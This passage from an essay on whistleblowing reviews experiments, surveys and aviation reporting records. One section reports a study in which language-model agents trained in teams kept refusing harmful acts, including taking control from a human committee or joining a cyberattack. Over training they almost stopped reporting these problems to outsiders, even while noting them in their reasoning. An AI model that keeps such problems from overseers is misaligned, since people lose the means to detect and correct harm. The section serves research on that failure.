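Butler and colleagues varied three things. Some employees were offered 10 units for reporting, which turned its cost of 5 into a gain of 5. Some knew that the public could send a happy, neutral or unhappy face to anyone who reported. In some sessions the public knew that the manager's offence cost them money, while in others only the firms knew. The table gives the share of employees who said they would report.

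| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harm hidden from the public, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Harm hidden from the public, messages | 9% | 40% |
| Harm visible to the public, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Harm visible to the public, messages | 18% | 57% |

In three of the four rows of the table, the reward raised reporting by between 31 and 40 percentage points. It made no difference in the fourth, where the harm was visible and the public could not send messages. Butler and colleagues speculate that payment weakened a moral motive that visible harm had strengthened, or that turning down the money let employees prove to themselves that they were loyal. Each figure in the table comes from only 20 to 34 employees, so the exception may not need much explanation.

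The messages carried no money, but they seem to have affected reporting. The prospect of messages lowered reporting by about 15 percentage points on average when the public did not know about the harm, and raised it by about the same amount when the public did. The evidence for the increase is weaker, and all of it came from employees who would also receive a reward. Butler and colleagues infer that employees expected an uninformed public to see them as disloyal and an informed public to be grateful.

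If employees kept quiet to avoid the public's disapproval, they were wrong to expect it, because disapproval was rare. Across all the sessions with messages, 63% of the public sent a happy face and 4% an unhappy one. Happy faces were more common where the harm was hidden (72% without a reward and 78% with one) than where it was visible (39% and 63%). The employees' mistake would resemble pluralistic ignorance, except that it was about outsiders. The evidence is indirect, however, because Butler and colleagues inferred what employees expected from what they did. Some members of the public may also have sent an unhappy face, or none, because they had lost money.

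Whether these results apply to a workplace depends partly on when the reward is paid. In the experiment, every report that took effect led to a fine for the manager, so the employee could count on her reward, but the engineer can't be sure that her report will succeed. She gains 4 if her colleagues back her and loses 6 if they do not, so she needs a 60% chance of support to break even. A reward of 5 for every report would lower that to 10%, while the same reward for successful reports only would lower it to 40%. Many reward programmes pay only for successful reports, so a witness who expects to stand alone may see little value in them.

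Only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law, and a report took effect in only three firms. Managers broke the law somewhat less often when employees could earn a reward, but the numbers are too small to establish that rewards deter wrongdoing.

### Rewards and amnesties for accomplices

The employees in Butler and colleagues' experiment had done nothing wrong, but the engineer's colleague had skipped a calibration, so an investigation could expose him too. Members of a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high, are in a similar position. Many competition authorities offer leniency, a reduced fine or none, to a member that confesses.

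A hypothetical example shows how leniency can weaken the trust between accomplices. Suppose two engineers have both altered test records, and each gains 4 as long as nobody finds out. If either reports, investigators discover both and each loses 10. Neither has a reason to report, so neither needs to trust the other.

The company then announces that it will spare whichever of them comes forward first. That person ends up with 0, and the other still loses 10. If both come forward, each has an even chance of being first. An engineer who fully trusts her partner to stay silent still keeps quiet, because 4 is better than 0. But if she thinks there is more than a 44% chance that he will report, she does better by reporting too.

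A reward for reporting first can make reporting an engineer's better choice, whatever she expects her partner to do. If the first to come forward receives 6, she gains more by reporting a silent partner than the 4 she would get if they both stayed silent. If he reports too, she still does better than if she had stayed silent.

Bigoni, Fridolfsson, Le Coq and Spagnolo tested such a reward in a repeated market game in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012). Butler and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2012 paper, report that rewarding the first player to report led to high rates of reporting and strongly deterred players from forming cartels. The theory predicts this result if a reward makes accomplices unable to rely on each other.

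Other experiments that Butler and colleagues review had more mixed results. In a market game played only once, Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) found that rewards encouraged reporting but did not lower prices. Abbink and Wu (2017) found that amnesty combined with rewards strongly deterred bribery when the two sides dealt with each other once, but less so when they dealt repeatedly. Coworkers deal with each other repeatedly, which is a reason for caution about expecting strong deterrence inside organisations, although the 2012 experiment found it in a repeated game too.

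These are the closest laboratory tests of Ercole's proposed amnesty for colleagues who support a report. Ercole would spare everyone who comes forward voluntarily, but the 2012 experiment rewarded only the first to come forward. In the example, sparing both engineers would lower the balancing point from 44% to 29%, because neither would risk coming second. It would also let both escape punishment, which might encourage others to alter records. A nurse who supports a colleague's report also may not know whether what she saw was misconduct, whereas a cartel member who confesses knows that an offence took place.

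### When protection makes reports less believable

Protecting people who report wrongdoing can encourage false reports as well as true ones. Critics of protection laws worry that an unproductive employee who expects dismissal might accuse her manager in order to keep her job. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested this in the laboratory. In the first version of their study, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), they found that easily obtained protection increased both true and false reports. The false ones gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Stricter protection, which they call "fact-based", reduced these problems.

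In a hypothetical example, a prosecutor loses 7 points for each investigation and gains 10 for each wrongdoer she catches. She will investigate only if at least 70% of reports are true.

| | No protection | Easy protection | Strict protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports | 18 | 30 | 27 |
| False reports | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Share of reports that are true | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Does the prosecutor investigate? | Yes | No | Yes |
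| Wrongdoers caught | 18 | 0 | 27 |

Easy protection brings in 12 more true reports than no protection, but the prosecutor cannot tell them from the 20 false ones, so she ignores them all. Honest employees then have less reason to report, since nothing happens when they do. Dishonest employees still gain protection by reporting, so the share of true reports falls further. In practice, honest reporting probably would not stop entirely, because managers who no longer fear an investigation will commit more offences, giving honest employees more to report.

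Mechtenberg and colleagues (2018) attributed the disappointing effect of whistleblower protection on deterrence to unfounded claims. In the later version of the study, *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) again found that protection increased reporting but improved neither detection nor deterrence, but they concluded that false claims and less informative reports were not the only causes. Lost credibility therefore explains at most part of why the extra reports achieved so little.

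If reports lose credibility, the problem in Ercole's model could also get worse, because a manager who doubts them will ask for more corroboration and so receive less of it.

An organisation that introduces protection can look for the credibility problem in its own records by counting how many reports it receives, how many it investigates and how many of those turn out to be true. If it investigates the same proportion of reports as before but confirms a smaller share of them, false or mistaken claims have probably increased. If the share confirmed holds steady but it investigates a smaller proportion, the problem more likely lies with the people who receive the reports.

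### Whether one report encourages another

Reuben and Stephenson tested whether reporting spreads by checking whether students who had seen someone else report in one round were more likely to report in the next. With random placement, seeing a report made almost no difference. With voting, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether it did. The odds that a student would lie, however, more than doubled after she had seen someone else lie, and fell by around three-quarters or more after she had seen the authority punish someone else.

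Reporting had little chance to spread in the game because one report was enough to bring an inspection. Nobody needed a colleague's support, and anyone could leave the reporting to someone else. The game is therefore closer to Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma than to the engineer's problem.

Butler and colleagues deliberately made the witnesses' decisions independent. The computer chose one of the two employees at random and applied only her answer, so neither could protect the other or leave the reporting to her. Employees therefore responded to the reward because of the money and to the messages because of an audience outside the firm. Their expectations about what a colleague would do could not explain either effect. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' study, credibility depends on whether the prosecutor expects a report to be true.

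Of all these studies, the experiments with cartels come closest to making one potential reporter's choice depend on another's. But a cartel member who expects someone else to report has a reason to report because she fears coming second. A nurse who expects a colleague to support her has a different reason, so a policy that motivates the cartel member may do nothing for the nurse. For example, an amnesty might get two people who altered records to report each other without making either more willing to support an innocent witness.

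To study the engineer's problem, experimenters could show two employees the same offence and have the authority act only if both report it. They could tell some pairs that most earlier employees had reported and tell other pairs nothing, while keeping the payoffs the same. If the informed pairs reported more, it would be because they were more likely to expect each other to report.

The experimenters would also have to make the evidence less clear. Reuben and Stephenson's students saw exactly what each person had drawn and stated, and the authority never made a mistake. In the 2010 survey of US federal employees, the most common concern about reporting was not having enough proof. When witnesses are unsure what they saw, they have more reason to wait for each other, and an authority has more reason to doubt a lone report. Experiments with perfect evidence may therefore understate how much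 witnesses depend on each other.

The stakes were small too. A student whom every group rejected lost about $3 in expected honest earnings over three rounds. Butler and colleagues' employees paid $2.50 to report, in a session of at most 90 minutes, and none of them would later need a reference from the manager or have to keep working with him. The teams' loyalty came from three shared tasks at the start of the session, and employees decided in advance, without the anger or fear of having just seen an offence. The 19% who would pay to report in the first row of Butler and colleagues' table could be far from the figure in any real firm. The direction of an effect, such as more reporting when it pays, is more likely to carry over to real firms than its size.

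### AI agents that refuse but do not report

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would report wrongdoing. Zarov and colleagues trained a language model to work in teams of its own copies, with one copy acting as chief executive and up to eight as specialists. The copies exchange messages, and training rewards all of them for the team's result. At ten checkpoints during training, they put the model through three scenarios in which agents could do something harmful, refuse, or report the problem to people outside the group.

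In one scenario, which is close to the engineer's, simulated engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report and could also tell a regulator about it. At every checkpoint, at least 99% refused to sign. The share who also told the regulator started at 68%, fell below 40%, returned to 68% and ended at 53%. The difference between the first and last checkpoints was not statistically significant.

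In the other two scenarios, agents could take control away from a human committee or join a cyberattack. They did neither, but their reporting declined. At the first checkpoint, they reported the problem to a person outside the group in most or all runs. By the later checkpoints they almost never did, and reporting did not recover. For most of the training, they still recognised in their written reasoning that something was wrong.

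Refusing to take part and reporting are separate behaviours here, and a test that measured only refusal would have missed the decline in reporting. The distinction matters in human organisations too. If an engineer refuses to sign a false report without reporting it to anyone, the report may still go out if her manager finds someone else to sign.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the team. They say their experiments do not isolate the cause. They did not train a comparable model to work alone, so they cannot tell whether training in teams was responsible. They also cite Agrawal and colleagues (2025), who found that single agents reported less when their tasks were more complex or gave them other options, which suggests that reporting can fall without a group.

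Nothing in the results shows that agents stopped reporting because they expected other agents to stay silent. The model did reason about other agents in a separate game, where a risky option yielded a reward only if at least six of eight agents chose it. The share choosing it fell from 98% to 56% during training, and the agents' reasoning increasingly mentioned the safety of the guaranteed alternative. But that game involved no wrongdoing to report, so it cannot explain why agents stopped reporting in the scenarios.

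Bicchieri's test for human norms would also work with agents. Researchers could tell one group of agents that most others in the same position had reported wrongdoing, tell a second group that most had not, and keep the scenario otherwise the same. If both groups reported equally rarely, their expectations about others would be an unlikely cause of the low reporting, and rewarding reports during training would be more promising than trying to change those expectations.

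## Surveys and field experiments on hidden agreement and safe reporting

Learning what her colleagues think can correct an employee's mistaken belief that nobody would support her. If she fears her manager, she needs a way to report that hides her identity or doesn't require her to be the first to report. Researchers have tried both remedies outside the laboratory, mostly on separate problems.

### Measuring misread opinion

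To test whether people misread each other, researchers ask each person what she thinks and how many others she thinks agree, then compare the guesses with the true share. Suppose 80 of 100 engineers say privately that they would back a colleague who reported a missing test result, but their average guess is that 45 would. They underestimate support by 35 points, and the typical engineer wrongly believes that most of her colleagues disagree with her, which is called pluralistic ignorance. If the average guess were 60, the engineers would still be underestimating support, but the typical engineer would know that most of her colleagues agreed with her.

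Prentice and Miller (1993) found pluralistic ignorance about alcohol on US college campuses: students tended to think that their peers were more comfortable with drinking than they were themselves. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) cite another case from 1968, when most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

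Surveys of hidden agreement compare people's own views with their guesses about what others think. People may give the answer they think the surveyor wants, and they may guess carelessly about others. Bursztyn and colleagues guarded against both problems when they asked married Saudi men whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. To encourage careful guesses, they offered a $20 gift card for the most accurate one in each session. In a separate national survey of about 1,500 men, they let half the respondents conceal their own answers by reporting only how many statements in a list they agreed with.

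The list method estimates how many people agree with a sensitive statement by comparing two groups. Suppose one group sees three unrelated statements and agrees with 1.6 of them on average. A second group sees the same three plus the sensitive one, and agrees with 2.4. The difference of 0.8 means that about 80% agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has said which statements he agrees with. In the Saudi survey, support for women working was 80% by this method and 82% when the question was direct, so politeness towards the surveyor probably explains little of the support.

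### What Saudi men did after learning each other's views

For their main experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew half of the others. 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63% did. Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, though many of the men didn't meet the stricter definition because they expected a majority to agree.

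A random half of the men saw a chart of how the men in their session had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381.

| | Men who saw no chart | Men who saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
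| Months later: wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Months later: wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Months later: wife had one | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Months later: would sign her up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
| Months later: average guess of support among neighbours | 44% | 57% |

All these differences except the one in employment are statistically significant. The later figures depend on husbands' reports about their wives, and the extra applications may have come partly from the job service, which more of the informed men had joined. A second experiment avoids both problems. A Saudi survey company was recruiting about 300 women for a day's work and told a random group that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. This information raised the share who chose a higher-paid job outside the home over a similar job at home by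 15 percentage points, from 18%. Company records show that it also raised the share who turned up for the outside job by 11 points, from 15%.

The last row of the table suggests that a single correction has a limited effect on beliefs. Men who had seen a chart showing, on average, 87% support in their session later guessed that only 57% of their neighbours felt the same way. They may have forgotten the figure, or decided that the men at the hotel were unusual. If a company published one staff survey and never mentioned it again, its employees might drift back towards their old guesses.

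Few wives in Saudi Arabia worked outside the home at the time (4% in the national survey), so the men learned that others approved of something hardly anyone did. When approval and behaviour conflicted in a similar way in Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator game, beliefs about approval had no significant effect. But most of the Saudi men already favoured the change, and only the fear of disapproval may have held them back. A man could also sign his wife up whether or not other men did the same. If an employee who reports her manager needs colleagues to confirm what she saw, their approval alone is not enough.

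Misperceptions were largest among men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and very small among those who discussed it often. Men who knew more people in the room also guessed more accurately. These are correlations, but they fit Bicchieri's account of pluralistic ignorance. Staff who can't discuss a confidential report could still discuss invented cases and say what they would do.

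The wording of the question matters too. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working, but its questions about the effect on the family produced markedly different patterns. Someone who thinks women should be allowed to work may still think that a mother's job harms her children. Likewise, nearly all of a company's staff might agree that people should be free to report wrongdoing, while far fewer would sign a statement supporting a colleague who had accused their team leader. A survey meant to encourage people to report wrongdoing should ask whether staff would sign such a statement.

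### Making a norm visible in schools

People can learn what others think from a chart or from watching someone they know. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016), in *Changing climates of conflict*, tested the second route in 56 schools with 24,191 students. They mapped the social network of every school. In a random selection of schools, they picked a random "seed group" of 20 to 32 students and encouraged them to take a public stand against the kinds of conflict typical of their school.

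These schools recorded fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than the other schools. Paluck and colleagues first estimated the reduction at 30%, then revised it to 25% in a published *Correction*. Because they had picked the seed groups at random, some groups included, by chance, more "social referents", the researchers' term for students who attract a lot of attention from others. The effect was stronger in schools whose seed groups had more social referents, according to the abstract of *Changing climates of conflict*, and the network data indicate that these students spread the view that conflict was less normal.

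The average school had about 430 students, so a seed group made up only 5% to 7% of it, far below the quarter of the group that Centola and colleagues' confederates had to make up to replace a name. But most of the conflict in the schools remained, so they did not switch from one stable pattern to another. A small group can apparently shift a norm part of the way without reaching a tipping point.

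If a company's records of misconduct fell by a quarter, employees might be behaving better or reporting less. In the schools, the change in how students saw conflict suggests that they were behaving better. But a company that wants more reporting should expect recorded misconduct to rise before it falls.

The seed students also took a smaller risk than a whistleblower does, because they spoke against a type of behaviour without having to accuse anyone. A company could copy this by asking well-regarded employees to say publicly that they would back a colleague who reported a problem. The school results suggest choosing employees whom others watch, who are not necessarily the most senior. They would be prominent in Acemoglu and Jackson's sense, at least among their own colleagues.

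### Why acting only on reports can silence people

Encouragement from colleagues is of limited use to someone whose manager can work out that she reported him. *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2013) models a manager who threatens to retaliate if anyone investigates him. He can see whether an investigation begins, but not whether the witness has sent a report.

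Suppose the company investigates only when a witness reports. Any investigation then shows the manager that she talked, so if the manager threatens to harm her by 10, she expects to lose 10 by reporting. If she believes the threat, she says nothing, no investigation follows and the manager never has to carry out the threat. The company receives no complaints and cannot tell whether its managers are honest or its staff are too frightened to report.

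Now suppose the company investigates 20% of managers nobody has reported and 40% of those somebody has. The witness faces an expected punishment of 2 if she keeps quiet and 4 if she reports, so reporting adds only 2. The manager would also have to punish her in a fifth of cases even if she kept quiet. Retaliation takes effort and may attract attention, so at some point he will do better to behave.

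In the model, whether the witness reports depends on the ratio between the two rates of investigation, as long as the manager's conduct stays the same. If the company raises the rates from 20% and 40% to 40% and 80%, it doubles the benefits and harms she can expect from an investigation, whether or not she reports. She therefore makes the same choice, but a dishonest manager is twice as likely to be investigated. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend making the ratio low enough for people to start reporting, then raising both rates by the same proportion.

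This advice requires the company to ignore some reports it could have acted on and to investigate some innocent managers. Staff who already think nothing will be done might see the ignored reports as confirmation. Even so, the published version of the paper, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, maintains that organisations shut down communication when they respond too readily to information.

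The 2013 draft gives a possible example from British accounting. Until 2004, the UK's Financial Reporting Review Panel examined company accounts only after a complaint. It then began examining a significant number of companies every year without waiting for one. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. Auditors who had kept quiet may have realised that an inquiry would no longer suggest they had complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote, because European accounting standards were changing over the same period.

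### A survey in which no "yes" proves a complaint

An organisation can create the same doubt when it records an answer, before anyone decides whether to investigate. In a garbled survey, the computer keeps every "yes" but changes a fixed share of "no" answers to "yes". If a manager sees a leaked "yes", he can't tell whether the employee complained or the computer changed her answer.

Suppose 1,000 workers answer a question about harassment, 100 of them say "yes", and the computer switches 20% of the "no" answers. It switches 180 of the 900, so the record shows 280 complaints. Only 36% of those are real, which is what protects the people who made them. The organisation can still work out the true share, because it knows the switching rate. If s is the share who said "yes", R the recorded share and π the switching rate, then:

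R = s + (1 − s)π, so s = (R − π)/(1 − π).

Here s is (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80, or 10%, which is correct. If the computer switched each "no" by chance, the number switched would vary, so the estimate would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. Choosing the 20% of records in advance, for example two in every ten, reduces the typical error to about half a point.

In an older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, respondents do the randomising themselves. A respondent might roll a die in private, say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened worker can roll a 1 and still say "no". If enough workers do that, the remaining "yes" answers are mostly real complaints, so saying "yes" no longer protects anyone. When a computer does the switching, respondents can't undo it, but they have to trust that it works as promised.

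### The garment workers

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on safe reporting at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to hear from workers. Workers there have reason to fear being identified. VoxDev, an economics site, cites research in which people who reported violence by a co-worker had large losses in employment and earnings for at least five years, though the violence itself may have caused some of those losses.

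Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers from two factories outside working hours, when they could talk in private. They asked whether the workers' own line supervisors had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Some workers answered ordinary questions. Others first heard that the system would record at least one in five responses as "yes", so anyone who said "yes" would not be the only one.

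| | Reported with ordinary questions | Added by garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are large partly because the starting figures are so small. Only about six or seven of the roughly 400 workers in the comparison group reported either one. The percentage-point increases are a better guide to the effect and are similar for all three kinds of harassment.

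Some workers may have misunderstood the system, since 9% got at least one of two test questions about it wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted these workers as having said "no", garbling still raised reporting by 3.6 to 3.8 points for every kind of harassment. The longer explanation does not seem to have made workers trust the interviewers more in general, because those who heard it were no more open on the next sensitive question, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, which everyone answered without garbling. Boudreau and colleagues accept that this evidence is not conclusive, and suggest repeating the survey with a switching rate of only 1 in 100. If reporting rose just as much, the reassuring wording would explain the increase.

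Other ways of building trust were less effective. Friendly conversation about family and hobbies had no significant effect overall, and it may have made men warier of the interviewers, all of whom were women. Leaving out questions that identified the worker's team and supervisor had no clear effect either. Garbling changed men's reporting of threats by 12 points and women's by 3.

The experiment is good evidence that fear of exposure suppresses reports, but it is less clear how that fear depends on colleagues. Nobody told the workers what their colleagues thought, so the increase did not come from correcting pluralistic ignorance. But the promise that they would not be the only ones saying "yes" gave them safety in numbers as well as deniability. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group deniability without mentioning the other complaints.

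The survey also does not show what happens once a firm starts acting on the answers. The workers knew that senior managers would see only combined results. If a recorded "yes" could keep a supervisor from being promoted, some workers might make false accusations and some supervisors might demand that everyone say "no". A single recorded "yes" would also be weak evidence. At the rates in this survey, only about 29% of recorded complaints of sexual harassment were real. Boudreau and colleagues therefore suggest mild responses, such as sending the supervisor to a training seminar or looking more closely at his work, and consider dismissal disproportionate.

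### Reports that wait for a second name

A garbled survey can reveal how much harassment there is, but a victim who wants the firm to deal with a particular supervisor must eventually be identifiable. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed an information escrow, in which a victim gives her complaint to a trusted third party, who keeps it sealed until someone else files a complaint against the same person and then releases both. Callisto, a system for survivors of sexual assault on US campuses, applies the same idea.

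The escrow removes most of the risk of going first. The engineer in the earlier examples needed a 60% chance of support before she would report openly. If she deposits a sealed report, she still gains 4 if a second person comes forward, but she loses nothing, instead of 6, if nobody does, so even a small chance of a match makes it worthwhile. If she thinks there is a 10% risk that an unmatched report will leak and she will lose the full 6, she needs about a 13% chance of a match. Silence can still be self-fulfilling, because if everyone expects the escrow to stay empty, even a small risk of a leak will deter them from using it.

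How often a deposit matches another depends on how many victims the wrongdoer has and how many of them use the system. The table assumes that victims decide independently whether to use it.

| People the wrongdoer has harmed | Chance of a match if 20% of victims use the escrow | Chance of a match if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 49% | 88% |

A sole victim never gets a match in an escrow, and Boudreau and colleagues think many of the Bangladeshi workers were sole victims. When at least one surveyed worker in a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that another did was only 8%. It was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. They conclude that escrows are unlikely to help isolated victims, and that a firm that investigates only after several complaints would miss most cases.

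But their figures probably overstate the isolation, because they come from about seven surveyed workers in each team, while the average team had 53 members. If 7.7% of a whole team would report sexual harassment in a garbled survey, as the surveyed workers did, the team would contain about four such people. Teams typically had two supervisors, so many of these victims would presumably share a supervisor with another victim. An escrow open to the whole team could therefore find more matches than the 8% suggests, if victims knew about it and used it. The argument against requiring several complaints still holds, because some victims will be alone and others will never come forward.

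Escrows can fail in other ways. The harm continues while a report sits sealed. Someone who would otherwise have gone straight to a manager willing to act on a single complaint may instead wait for a match that never comes. In a small team, a supervisor who learns that he has two accusers may guess who they are. Two people with a grudge can also agree to name the same innocent person. An escrow is therefore safer alongside a direct reporting channel than in place of one.

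Few matches in such a system could mean that most wrongdoers have only one victim or that hardly anyone uses the system, so the number of matches alone would not show how well it works. An organisation could tell these explanations apart by comparing the number of deposits with the number of victims estimated from a garbled survey.

### When colleagues' real views are discouraging

Private support was already high in all the successful attempts to correct beliefs in Saudi Arabia. Where support is low, correcting beliefs could discourage reporting. Suppose engineers in two departments will report a problem only if they expect at least half of their colleagues to back them. In one department, 70% would back a reporter but people guess 40%, so publishing the true figure would make them willing to report. In the other, 35% would back a reporter but people guess 55%, so publishing the true figure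 would make them unwilling to report.

The Saudi results fit the first half of this prediction better than the second. Among men who had not overestimated support in their session, the chart raised sign-ups from 21% to 34%. Among those who had overestimated it, sign-ups went from 31% to 28%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant either. So the theory implies a danger of discouraging people, but this experiment does not establish it.

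A manager could try to avoid the danger by running the survey first and publishing the result only if it is good. That might work once, but staff who know about a survey and never hear the result will probably assume the worst, and in later years they will read every missing result as bad news. Asking a small sample of staff before announcing a full survey would be less risky.

An accurate average can mislead people too. Suppose 70% of a company would back a reporter, but only two of the nine people in an engineer's test group would. She might speak up because of the published figure, then find little support where she most needs it. Results for each team would be more useful to her, but in a group of nine they could reveal how individuals answered. Garbling the answers would hide them, but with so few people the estimate would be too rough to rely on.

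News about colleagues also does little to change what employees believe about their managers. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) describe general rules about speaking up that employees take for granted, such as never embarrassing the boss in public. An engineer who learned such a rule under one manager may keep following it under another who would welcome her report. She would probably stop only after seeing the new manager respond well to someone else's report.

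## Records from aviation, hospitals and company hotlines

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

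The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted pilots to report such mistakes, but it could also fine them or suspend their licences. It started a reporting programme in May 1975 and handed it over to NASA, which has run it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976 with FAA funding. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's reason for handing it over, which was that its role as an enforcer would discourage people from trusting the programme.

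### What happens to a pilot's report

Suppose a pilot flies through the altitude she was cleared for. She reports it on a form that has a strip at the top for her name and address. Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days, and one may phone her with questions. They send back the strip, remove anything else that could identify her and destroy the original report. Reports they choose for fuller analysis go into a public database without names.

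She can also use the strip to prove that she reported within ten days. If she does, and the FAA learns of the incident from another source, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the other conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. A rule like this would not protect a manager who deliberately left a failed test out of a report.

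ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it alerts those who can fix it, such as airports and manufacturers. It also publishes extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter. This makes the norm of reporting visible even though the reports are confidential, because any pilot can read what others have admitted to without learning who they are.

| Period | Reports to ASRS |
|---|---|
| First years | About 400 a month |
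| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2021 | 85,541 |
| 2023 | 106,087, or 8,841 a month |
| 2025 | About 11,000 a month |

The last figure comes from AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025). The 39% fall in 2020 coincided with the pandemic, when there was much less flying to report on, so it is weak evidence of any change in trust.

AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA took the rise in reports in 2023, which brought them almost back to their 2019 level, as a sign of a healthy safety culture. That may be right, but the programme's long-run growth has other possible causes. Pilots can now file online, and airlines' own reporting programmes pass reports on electronically. Filing is also free and can protect pilots from a penalty, so they have a reason to report anything that might get them into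 trouble, and NASA encourages them to file whenever they are in doubt.

ASRS alerts suggest that the threshold for filing a report has fallen. Up to the end of 2013, ASRS issued about one alert for every 190 reports, going by NASA's totals. Over the next ten years it issued about one for every 600. The rate has since partly recovered, to between one in 300 and one in 400. Many of the extra reports presumably describe hazards that NASA already knew about, although analysts with more to read may also have become more selective about issuing alerts.

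ASRS is better evidence that a reporting norm can last than that a collapsed norm can recover. NASA's published figures include no count of reports from before the programme, so they don't show how often pilots would have reported to someone they trusted less.

### A collapse and recovery in Denmark

The number of reports sent to Denmark's aviation regulator halved between 1996 and 1998, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007). In 1997 the country's freedom-of-information law had forced the regulator to reveal the contents of reports it had received. Airlines protested, and the accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information.

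Denmark's parliament voted unanimously in 2001 to change the law on reporting aviation incidents. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must now report incidents and can be fined if they don't. Someone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An employer can still retrain a controller whose report reveals a gap in her skills. The reports can no longer be obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and leaking a reporter's name is an offence. At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open.

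Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the country's official paper for an international conference, records a rise of more than 75% in reports about flight operations over the system's first two years, compared with the old voluntary reports. In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds. About 24% were in a new category for air traffic control, which brought in many incidents of a type that nobody had reported before. The annual total stayed at about the same level, averaging 3,700 up to March 2007.

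The total of 3,617 includes new categories, so the 75% rise is a fairer measure of the recovery than a comparison with the halved total of 1998. If flight reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them back to about 88% of that level. Neither source gives the 1996 figure, so we can't be sure that the recovery was complete.

The threat of disclosure lasted from 1997 until the new law, and reporting recovered within months of the threat being removed. Monthly reports ranged from a low of 205 in December 2001 to a high of 444 in September 2003. The quick recovery suggests that pilots had been silent mainly because they had good reason to fear disclosure. If they had been silent mainly because they expected each other to be, reporting might have stayed low after the threat ended.

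But Denmark made reporting compulsory on the same day, and a legal duty can change what people expect of each other. In the threshold model, a push strong enough to carry reporting past the tipping point also produces a quick recovery, so the Danish figures fit both accounts.

One detail of the law makes each person's decision to report depend on whether others will. If a pilot reports a near miss that a controller caused, the controller is safe only if she has reported it too. Suppose the time and embarrassment of reporting amount to a loss of 1 for her, while an incident that comes out through the pilot alone means a loss of 10. Leaving aside the fine for silence, she should report whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that he will. He can reason in the same way about her. This resembles the leniency schemes for cartels, except that everyone who reports is spared, whether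 or not they are first. It also gives people who don't care about the norm a reason to report.

Fear can return just as quickly. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility had to stop because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a criminal case against three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The prospect of a trial was enough to discourage reporting. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, said the case halved the number of reports, according to the journalist Julian Moxon in FlightGlobal. The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen find more widely that reports rise sharply after a move to confidentiality and drop, sometimes to nothing, when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who made them.

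### What a rising count can mean

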